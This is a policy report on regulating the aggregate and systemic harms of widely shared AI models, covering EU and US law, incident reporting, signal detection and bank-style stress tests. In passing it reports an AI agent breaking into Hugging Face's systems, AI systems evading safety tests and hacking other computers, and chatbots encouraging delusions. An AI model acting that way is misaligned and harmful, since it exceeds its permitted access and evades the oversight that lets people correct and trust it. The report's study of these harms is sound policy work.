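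Hacker and colleagues also object to the requirement that a systemic risk affect the EU market, because damage to democratic debate or to people's dignity may have no obvious economic effect. This seems a less serious obstacle, since lawyers are practised at finding economic effects, as Hacker and colleagues themselves do for discrimination. The requirement is still odd, because the EU's law on online platforms has the same legal basis in the EU treaties and does not include it.

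Carey makes a different criticism of the Act. He argues that models contain only the potential for systemic risk and that systems turn it into harm, because a model does nothing until somebody builds it into a system. Yet the Act places most duties on the model's developer. A company that puts the model in a product classed as minimal risk may have few duties or none, even if that product is where the harm occurs.

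Carey goes further and holds that any system built on a model with systemic risk necessarily carries that risk. This is too strong. A bank's chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours gives a hacker very little access to the underlying model's capabilities. The claim is closer to the truth for correlated failure than for hacking, because the chatbot would fail along with every other product built on the model if the model failed.

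There is still a good practical case for narrow rules. Carey concedes that heavier duties for everyone who adapts a model could overwhelm small firms and scatter responsibility among them. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may want to spare small companies, draw a clear line for everyone and direct inspectors to the most likely sources of trouble. A developer that runs its model on its own machines also knows how many business customers it has, while the customers themselves do not. If only one company in the value chain has to look for aggregate harm, it should probably be the developer.

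These reasons for regulating few companies don't justify limiting the risks those companies must consider. The Act could keep its threshold of 10²⁵ operations for deciding who has duties but drop the words that tie systemic risk to advanced capabilities, roughly as Hacker and colleagues propose. OpenAI would then have to consider loneliness or hallucinations across all its users, and a start-up with twelve employees would have no new duties.

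### How the Digital Services Act differs

The EU's Digital Services Act already works more like this. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, regardless of how sophisticated their technology is.

Hacker and colleagues set out the four kinds of systemic risk that these companies must assess: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health, children and people's physical or mental well-being, along with gender-based violence. A recital mentions behavioural addictions. The companies must consider how the design and use of their services contribute to each risk, then take steps to reduce it. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year.

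Two of the three test cases become much easier under this law. Discrimination on a very large platform plainly counts as a systemic risk, without any need to compare advanced models with older ones. Emotional dependence on a chatbot within such a platform falls under mental well-being. The Commission has also acted sooner under this law against an actual harm from generative AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026, after Grok's sexualised images appeared there. That was seven months before it could enforce the AI Act's rules for models.

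However, the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines, so it does not cover a model that a company sells to hospitals or employers. It applies to ChatGPT only to the extent that ChatGPT works as a platform or search engine. Hacker and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search function as a very large search engine.

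The Digital Services Act widens the range of harms that a company must consider, but it treats each service separately. Ten rival services with 40 million users each would all fall below the threshold for its strictest rules. Even if each had 50 million, none would have to examine their combined effect, because companies' assessments must be "specific to their services". Correlated hiring errors fall almost completely outside the law, because they arise across employers that are not platforms.

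Both laws apply when a platform builds a model into its service. Under a recital in the AI Act, a very large platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act is generally presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant new systemic risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues argue that this works only if the platform considers the risks of the model and the platform combined. For example, a biased answer poses a different risk when a recommendation algorithm shows it to a million people than when one person reads it.

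### What the EU has enforced so far

The model rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order a provider to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

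Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Only the question about monitoring bears on aggregate harm. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

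The emphasis on security is understandable. In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Regulators will naturally attend to an intrusion like that before a gradual change in a hundred million people, because the intrusion has a date, a victim and a culprit.

They are also short of staff. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. This is sensible advice for such a small office, but it would leave even less time to oversee the widespread use of ordinary models.

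Outside help may make up for some of this. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to a model that it should add to the list. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model. The last channel could help identify shared faults if several companies reported the same one. A job applicant is less likely to complain, because she can't tell that the same model was behind her rejections.

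The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that employment systems are among those postponed. For at least another year, Europe's regulators won't even have assessments of individual hiring tools that someone could compare to find shared errors. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. The same amendments set an earlier date, 2 December 2026, for a ban on a more visible harm, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

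### A single incident in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk".

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". If a chatbot with a billion users seriously injured one in a million of them each year by giving bad medical advice, it would injure 1,000 people a year, about 20 times the law's threshold. But each injury would be a separate incident, so the harm would not count as a catastrophic risk under this definition.

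Deleting the words "single incident" would not be enough to change that. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a shared model failed in every California hospital on the same morning and 200 patients died, that would be a single incident well above the threshold, but it would fall outside the definition unless the model had done one of those things.

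New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments agreed with the governor then replaced that definition with California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the harm to come from a single incident. New York gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, but the shorter deadline doesn't help with harms that don't count as incidents.

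Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits make it harder for a company to neglect its own safety plan, but they can address aggregate harm only if the plan has to cover it. An auditor checking a plan for preventing catastrophes has no reason to examine effects on loneliness or hiring.

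This choice is defensible, because these laws are about disasters, and a definition with a number in it is easier to obey and enforce than one that mentions "society as a whole". States can also deal with slower harms in separate laws, as California did with SB 243. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. SB 53 never requires a count like this across all of a company's users, but SB 243 covers only one kind of product and one kind of harm.

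### The bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would apply product approval to the model itself rather than the products built on it, so it could catch a fault before many products inherit it, but it would have the same limits as any test before release.

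The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, differs more. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could in principle examine how people use a model as well as what it can do. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might help someone defrauded by an AI agent, but it would be a poor fit for a person who has gradually lost touch with friends, because that person is a user, not a third party, and could seldom prove that the model was the cause. Another provision would let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow, but a model could still spread to another 10,000 products without becoming more capable.

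## How could reporting and monitoring be organised?

Current laws mostly require companies to report serious incidents one at a time, and seldom require anyone to add up smaller harms across products. Vaccine regulators have added up reports of harm for decades. In the United States, anyone who falls ill after a vaccination can report it to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run. A single report proves little because the illness may be a coincidence, so the agencies look for illnesses that are reported more often than expected.

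Drug regulators need reports of side effects after approval because approval trials miss rare ones. Pfizer's main trial gave its COVID-19 vaccine to about 22,000 people and didn't reveal that the vaccine could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. VAERS, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, later received about one report of myocarditis for every 9,400 second doses among boys of 16 and 17, the group at highest risk. Even if everyone vaccinated in the trial had been a boy of that age, probably only two or three would have developed it.

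Doctors noticed the problem first and described their patients in medical journals, but they thought it affected vaccinated people in general. Dai and colleagues report that researchers found only later, by analysing VAERS reports, that the extra risk was among younger men. Breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start could have shown this sooner.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues want similar systems for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. As far as they know, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. It would have three components:

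- Individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system describe what happened to them. They may be users, relatives of users, or people about whom the system made a decision.
- Aggregation. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
- Action. Certain patterns in the reports lead the administrator to do something, such as investigate, warn people or withdraw a version of the model.

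One of their examples is a program that listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes. Doctors who find a mistake send the hospital a comment, the program's text and their own corrections. The hospital groups similar mistakes together. If the hospital found that the program often made mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule, it could tell the developer and warn its doctors to check those notes especially carefully.

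The choice of administrator affects how reports are checked and acted on. A developer that collects reports about its own model can check them against its records and fix the fault, but it can also ignore or hide them. A charity or public agency can put pressure on the developer through the press or the courts, but it may know nothing about the model beyond what people report. The hospital is in between, because it can't change the program but can change how its staff use it or stop paying for it.

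Many existing systems collect complaints without the other two components. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement action based on such patterns. By contrast, the FairFare project collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers and calculated their average earnings. Drivers used the figures to organise, and the figures also influenced legislation.

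Dai and colleagues allow the evaluated system to be an algorithm that several banks use, so in principle people could file reports about a foundation model across all the products built on it. But a customer who gets a bad answer from a bank's chatbot usually doesn't know which model produced it. The bank would have to add the model's name to the report, or the administrator would need a list of which products use which model.

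### How drug-safety officials find a signal

Once the reports are in one place, somebody has to decide which patterns deserve attention. Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine or what share of those with a side effect reported it. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio, requires neither figure because it compares reports only with other reports.

Suppose an agency has received 12,000 reports about chatbots, and 2,000 of them concern Model A. (All the numbers are invented.)

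| | Reports that mention delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |
| All other models | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the share of Model A's reports that mention delusions, divided by the same share for all other models:

(60 / 2,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6.

If only half as many of Model A's users had reported anything, the counts of 60 and 2,000 would both have halved and the ratio would still be 6. The ratio is therefore useful when most people never report, as long as they are about equally reluctant to report every kind of problem.

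As a common rule of thumb, drug safety specialists treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate, if it is based on at least three reports and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. The example passes easily, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 4.1 to 8.7.

A signal doesn't prove that Model A causes delusions, or even that its users have them more often. People who are already unwell may prefer Model A because it is more patient with them. A newspaper story could also have prompted some of the reports. If 40 of the 60 delusion reports arrived in the week after the story, and the agency counts those 40 as ordinary reports, the ratio falls to about 2. The ratio can also rise because a product has improved. If the developer fixed enough bugs to halve the other reports about Model A, from 1,940 to 970, the ratio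 would rise to almost 12 with no increase in delusion reports.

Investigators would therefore start by reading the 60 reports, removing duplicates and checking any transcripts to see whether the chatbot had encouraged the delusion. They could then look for the same pattern in evidence that doesn't depend on people choosing to report, such as hospital records or automated analysis of chatbot conversations, which Anthropic does with its Clio tool.

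The ratio also can't reveal a harm that all models cause at similar rates, which is a weakness that matters especially for foundation models. If every popular chatbot encouraged delusions equally often, reports of delusions would make up about the same share of each one's total, and the ratio would be about 1. To detect such a harm, the agency would need a baseline from outside the reports, such as the number of people who had a first psychotic episode each year before chatbots became common. VAERS analysts do something similar when they compare reports of an illness with how often it normally occurs.

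### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

Comparing reports across models also requires knowing how many people use each one. If Model A has 600 million users and the other models have 100 million between them, there is one report of delusions for every 10 million users of Model A and one for every two million users of the others. Per user, Model A then looks five times safer, despite its ratio of 6. It may actually be safer, or its users may complain less. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that reports can't show how large a risk is unless regulators also know how much people use a model and what they ask it.

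The best-known collections of AI incidents include only some incidents and lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that gathers news headlines from around the world. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, describes its contents as representative of "public incidents" rather than all known incidents. Dai and colleagues conclude that the most anyone can do with such collections is count news events by type and severity. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI, the count could double even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

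The entries also describe very different kinds of problems. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns police in New Orleans who used facial recognition software that the city had banned. This was a misuse of power, and the software may have worked as its maker intended, so the entry doesn't help estimate how often the software fails. Such collections still show what kinds of harm have happened at least once, and a regulator designing a reporting form could start with them.

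### Linking reports to data on use

Companies could give governments the missing totals needed to calculate incident rates. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes joining three kinds of data that different organisations now hold separately.

| Kind of data | Who usually has it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration | Companies that host models on their computers | Number of users; amount of use by industry and region; minutes of downtime |
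| Application use | Companies that build products on the models | Share of requests for CV screening or therapy; access to tools such as a web browser |
| Incidents and impacts | Users, regulators, researchers, statistical offices | Reports of harm; refused requests and closed accounts; employment figures |

Data on use, tests and complaints are more useful in combination. Data on use might show, for example, that employers across the economy screen CVs with the same few AI systems, so discrimination by one system would recur at many firms. A regulator would then know which hiring tools to test on the same applicants, and could look for applicants whom every tool rejects. When complaints arrived from several employers, it could also check whether their tools shared a model. That would deal with the problem described earlier, in which a rare fault injures ten people through ten different products.

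Governments already collect comparable data in other industries. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives combined figures from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer surveys. The country's financial regulator monitors how often payment services such as Visa go down. Similar figures for AI would show how many hospitals or employers an outage at one AI company would affect.

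Some of this information would be hard to get. For example, no company has a record of how people use a model that they have downloaded and run on their own machines. Stein and colleagues present a proposal rather than trial results, and they say researchers still need to compare how well different kinds of monitoring work. They cite research that found accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

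### Getting people to report

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems for medicine, transport and digital security. Most of their lessons are about getting honest and useful reports from people who may have reasons to keep quiet.

In aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA runs with the aviation regulator. In return, they get protection from lawsuits and from penalties such as licence suspension, and the public sees only anonymous versions of the reports. Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar protection for AI companies that report problems promptly, unless they have been wilfully negligent.

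A reporting system could combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. The main developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, while users and companies that build on the models could report anything else. Drug and medical device regulators already divide reporting this way. The compulsory list should start short because a vague duty produces so many trivial reports that officials can miss the serious ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) illustrates how hard it would be to write a complete list, since the harms can occur in many settings, take many forms and affect many kinds of people.

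A short list of severe events makes sense for a new agency with few staff, but it would leave out most aggregate harm. No developer would have to report a slight increase in loneliness, or a hiring tool that makes the same mistakes as its rivals. The agency would learn of those harms only through voluntary reports, if at all. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reporting works only if people can recognise a reportable event. A rejected applicant can't see that the same model rejected her elsewhere, and users in Anthropic's study often gave high ratings to conversations that may have harmed them. Usage statistics and regular surveys will probably be more informative about such harms than reports.

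Gailmard and colleagues would send reports to existing agencies where possible, so the drug regulator would receive reports of faulty medical software and the aviation authority reports of faulty cockpit software. This saves money and means that someone who understands the field reads each report. But if one model had caused both faults, the evidence would be split between two agencies, so their suggestion that agencies cross-reference reports matters more for foundation models than for most products.

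Universities could do some of the analysis. In the RADAR project, which began in 1998, American academics worked with regulators to investigate reports of drug reactions. They found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, and regulators changed drug labels as a result.

### Reporting flaws in the model itself

Some people find faults by looking for them, without being harmed. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues to make better use of such discoveries. At present, a researcher who finds a flaw can email the developer, who may never reply, or complain on social media. Many developers' terms of use also discourage outsiders from testing their models, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued.

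Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for describing a flaw, so that the developer can reproduce it and judge how urgent it is. They also want developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith, and they propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would keep a public record of known flaws and how developers responded.

The center is the part most relevant to shared failures, because models with similar training data or designs often have the same flaws. Security researchers already warn all the affected software companies when they find a security flaw in a component that many programs share. A similar warning about a foundation model could reach the makers of 1,000 products before most of their customers ran into the flaw.

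Flaw disclosure differs from aggregated reporting because it usually treats each flaw as a separate problem to fix. This works for a prompt that reliably makes a model leak private data, but less well for a slight bias that shows up only across thousands of decisions, or for an effect on people's habits that researchers could not quickly reproduce. Dai and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary and would use many of the mechanisms of flaw disclosure in their own system.

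### Privacy, money and control

Monitoring doesn't require a government archive of chat logs, which would be dangerous even if it helped to find harms, because the logs contain some of the most private things people write. A developer can run a program on its own machines to analyse conversations and hand over only totals. It can also add a small random error to each total, so that nobody can tell from the figures whether a particular person was counted. An error of about ten hardly matters in a count of 60,000 but would make a count of six useless, so this method works best for common harms. Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations, as WildChat did. Stein and colleagues note that this makes the sample unrepresentative, because people who know that others will read their conversations may behave differently or not take part.

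Voluntary reports are biased. Many people with a problem won't report it, some groups report more readily than others, and organised campaigns could flood the system, as already happens with online reviews. Statisticians can partly correct for differences between groups, and the agency can check a random sample of the reports in detail. For fairly common harms, it could also survey a random sample of users, which would include people who never complain. A survey would have to be impractically large to find a harm that affects one user in a million, so the agency would still have to rely on reports for the rarest harms.

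Reporting and monitoring also need funding. Charitable foundations fund many outside audits, and some projects end when the money runs out. A browser extension called UberCheats, which checked whether Uber had underpaid its drivers, no longer exists. Companies could fund the work, but Stein and colleagues cite research on medicines that found industry-funded monitoring was often poor. Governments could fund it instead, though Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. A government could start cheaply by cataloguing public reports and adding questions about AI to the forms its agencies already use.

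The most serious objection is that companies control the data and can ignore what others find. The Mozilla Foundation asked YouTube users to report videos they regretted watching, and found that the site's recommendations had led to a disproportionate number of them. YouTube responded publicly but never revealed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since usage figures for each industry could show competitors where to sell, and details of misuse could help attackers. Requiring a company to publish how much misuse it detects can even give it an incentive to search less thoroughly, because lower figures make it look better.

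Stein and colleagues mainly propose legal duties to provide specific data and access for independent researchers. A regulator could publish totals while letting approved researchers study the details under confidentiality rules. These researchers could then check the developer's figures, including how many cases its detectors miss. Sharing the data only with the regulator would be simpler, but Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality has created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries.

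### What experts think of incident reporting

Experts support reporting in principle. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and threats such as biological weapons. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that sharing incident reports and security information would be effective. Agreement was nearly as high for two measures taken before a model's release, risk assessments (70% to 86%) and outside audits (62% to 87%).

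These figures are weak evidence of how reporting would work in practice. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The main objections to reporting are that some of these assumptions won't hold. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and only 8% of participants worked in industry, where they might have learned more about the practical obstacles. The measure also consisted of disclosing incidents, near misses and security threats, so experts who supported it wouldn't necessarily support reporting the routine usage data that Stein and colleagues want.

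### An international body

A small country would struggle to detect rare harms alone. Finland and Norway together have about 11 million people. If all of them used a model that seriously harmed one user in a million each year, about 11 people would be harmed annually. If one victim in ten reported it, the two governments together would receive about one report a year. Drug regulators addressed this problem by pooling their data. A World Health Organization programme has collected reports of side effects since 1968, and most of the world's countries now contribute.

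In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for international oversight of AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the number of countries at about 30 by early November. But The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China were missing. Most leading developers are based there, so an institution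 without those countries would have little power to demand the developers' data.

*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments and leading AI companies promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities. Later that month, the head of the UN called for safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

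The September appeal was mainly a response to AI systems that had evaded safety tests and broken into other computers. Shared incident reports would help with those dangers, and could reveal a fault that had caused a few accidents in each of many countries. But the appeal doesn't mention monitoring how people use AI or how it affects them over time. The proposed institution would convene states when a model became capable enough, so it might never convene them over an older model that a billion people had come to depend on. To cover slow or widespread harms, its members would also have to agree to collect comparable figures on use and well-being every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

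## Could regulators limit total risk instead of judging each product?

Monitoring can show that a harm is building up, but someone also needs the power to limit it. Bank regulators gained such powers after the 2008 crisis, when supervising banks one at a time had failed to keep the system safe. This approach, called macroprudential regulation, aims to keep the whole system stable as well as each firm sound. Hacker and colleagues trace the EU's version to a 2009 report by a committee led by the French central banker Jacques de Larosière. The EU then set up the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor the financial system, and let authorities require banks to hold extra capital because of systemic risk.

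### How sound banks can form an unsound system

Suppose a country has two banks and two industries, farming and shipping. Each year, each industry has an 8% chance of a downturn, in which loans to it lose 8% of their value, and a 2% chance of a slump, in which they lose 20%. The two industries' outcomes are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than 7% of the value of its loans.

If one bank lends only to farmers and the other only to shipping companies, each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the chance that both fail is 10% × 10% = 1%. A cautious supervisor would advise each bank to spread its risks. If both banks then lend half their money to each industry, a downturn in one industry costs them only 4%, which they can survive. They fail only if at least one industry slumps or both have a downturn:

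(1 − 0.98²) + 0.08² = 3.96% + 0.64% = 4.6%.

Each bank is now less than half as likely to fail. But the banks hold the same loans, so they fail in the same years, and the chance that both fail has risen from 1% to 4.6%. Companies that all choose the most accurate AI model similarly reduce their individual risk but unintentionally raise the risk that they all fail together.

Banks can also hurt one another by protecting themselves. A bank that has lost money may sell assets to meet its capital requirement. The sale lowers the price of assets that other banks also hold, and those banks may then have to sell too.

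One remedy is a stress test, in which regulators estimate each large bank's losses in the same hypothetical recession and add them up. In 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest banks and estimated that they could lose $600 billion over two years. The regulators then told ten of the banks to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital.

Concentration limits cap a bank's exposure to any one borrower, normally at 25% of the bank's core capital under international rules. These limits protect each bank better than they protect the system, because a hundred banks can each lend the permitted amount to the same company. Regulators therefore also require the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital.

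### Rules for suppliers that everyone uses

Banks share suppliers as well as borrowers. Nikhil Rathi, who heads Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned that a breakdown at one widely used supplier can "reverberate across the financial system". The first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) found that outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

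DORA has applied since January 2025 and lets regulators supervise such suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how regulators choose which ones to supervise. Every financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts. Regulators combine these registers and assess how important each supplier is to the financial system, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. A supplier they consider critical can object before the decision becomes final.

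Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that regulators designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each has a lead overseer that can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes, with financial penalties in some circumstances. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, caution that regulators could still have limited control over cloud companies.

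Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), three regulators began overseeing the first four on 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Tech Monitor reports that they must also run resilience tests and assess themselves regularly.

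Neither list includes a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. That may change in Europe, since officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said such developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future. One official, Marc Andries, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. In Britain, Breeden (2026) confirmed on behalf of the Bank of England that an AI supplier could qualify if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

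Designation would help most if a model stopped working, because British oversight covers only the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to financial firms. A model that answered every request promptly but gave every bank the same bad advice might still count as resilient.

### A stress test for AI

Regulators could adapt the bank stress test to cover both outages and bad advice. Suppose four banks use the same model to check payments for fraud, and it stops working for a day. Each bank has a backup plan and reports how many payments the plan would cover. (All the numbers in both examples are invented.)

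| | Payments a day that the model checks | Payments the backup plan covers | Payments held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 400,000 | 360,000 | 40,000 |
| Bank B | 300,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| Bank C | 200,000 | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| Bank D | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 830,000 | 170,000 |

If each held-up payment costs £4, the banks' own estimates add up to a loss of £680,000. The regulator then compares their plans and finds that Bank D would call in staff, but A, B and C would all switch to the same second supplier. Each plan would work if only one bank needed the supplier, but together the three banks would need it to check 780,000 payments, and it has spare capacity for only 300,000. Another 480,000 payments would therefore be held up, raising the total loss to £2.6 million.

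Regulators have found this kind of inconsistency in real exercises. In November 2024 the Bank of England published the results of a test in which about 50 financial firms described how they would react to the same market shock. Some funds expected to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend.

Bad advice needs a different calculation, because nothing has visibly broken and no backup plan starts. Suppose ten investment funds use the same model, and for one day it wrongly tells each of them to sell £100 million of the same bonds. Every £100 million of sales lowers the price that all the sellers get by 0.5%. A fund that assumes it will be the only seller expects to lose £500,000, so the ten estimates add up to £5 million. If all ten sell, the price falls by 5%, each fund loses £5 million, and together they lose £50 million. With n funds, the total loss in millions of pounds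 is

n × (n × 0.5) = 0.5n²,

so doubling the number of funds that follow the advice quadruples the loss. (If the price later recovers, whoever bought the bonds gains much of this money. But a fund that had borrowed heavily could fail before then.)

The regulator could use the results to choose remedies. After the outage test, it could ask the banks to reserve backup capacity or choose different second suppliers. After the advice test, it could ask the developer to send updates to a few customers first, so that a fault doesn't reach every fund on the same day.

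To run either test, a regulator would need to know which firms use which model, for what and how much. It would also need to know how much spare capacity the suppliers have and whether two rival models run in the same data centre. Many firms could not supply all of this. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for the AI they built themselves.

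### What regulators had tried by the end of 2026

In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for doing too little about AI. It found that neither ran AI-specific stress tests (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the lawmakers that an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable (Claims Journal, 2026).

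The Bank denied that it was waiting to see what happened. In April, Breeden wrote that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, though the risk could grow quickly. The Bank was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and was developing simulations with foreign authorities to find out when AI trading agents would behave as a herd. Of the Bank's plans, these simulations come closest to a test of shared bad advice.

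By July the Bank was more worried about cyberattacks. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) wrote that the Bank's system-wide tests would probably have to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once. He added that AI could cause such disruption even without an attacker, because if it finds far more security flaws, every firm has to install far more software fixes in a hurry, and some will cause outages. These letters describe preparations and don't report the results of a completed test.

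A European Central Bank study of AI and financial stability, published in November, found that firms can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The bank advised firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and to keep backups with several suppliers and in several regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*. Firms that follow this advice separately may still choose the same backups.

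By contrast, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that US federal banking agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, and that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

### Could a cap on total harm work?

Governments already limit total emissions of some pollutants. Under the EU's emissions trading system, the authorities decide how much greenhouse gas power stations, factories and airlines may emit in total, issue permits for that amount, and lower it each year. Companies can trade permits, so those that can cut emissions cheaply do most of the cutting. A new factory doesn't raise the total, because it has to get its permits from the same limited supply.

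A cap on AI failures would have the same advantage over a product standard. Suppose a country allows at most 100 serious failures a day. If people hold a billion conversations a day with AI models, the average failure rate can be at most one in 10 million. If use doubles, the permitted rate halves to one in 20 million, whereas a product standard would stay the same and allow twice as many failures.

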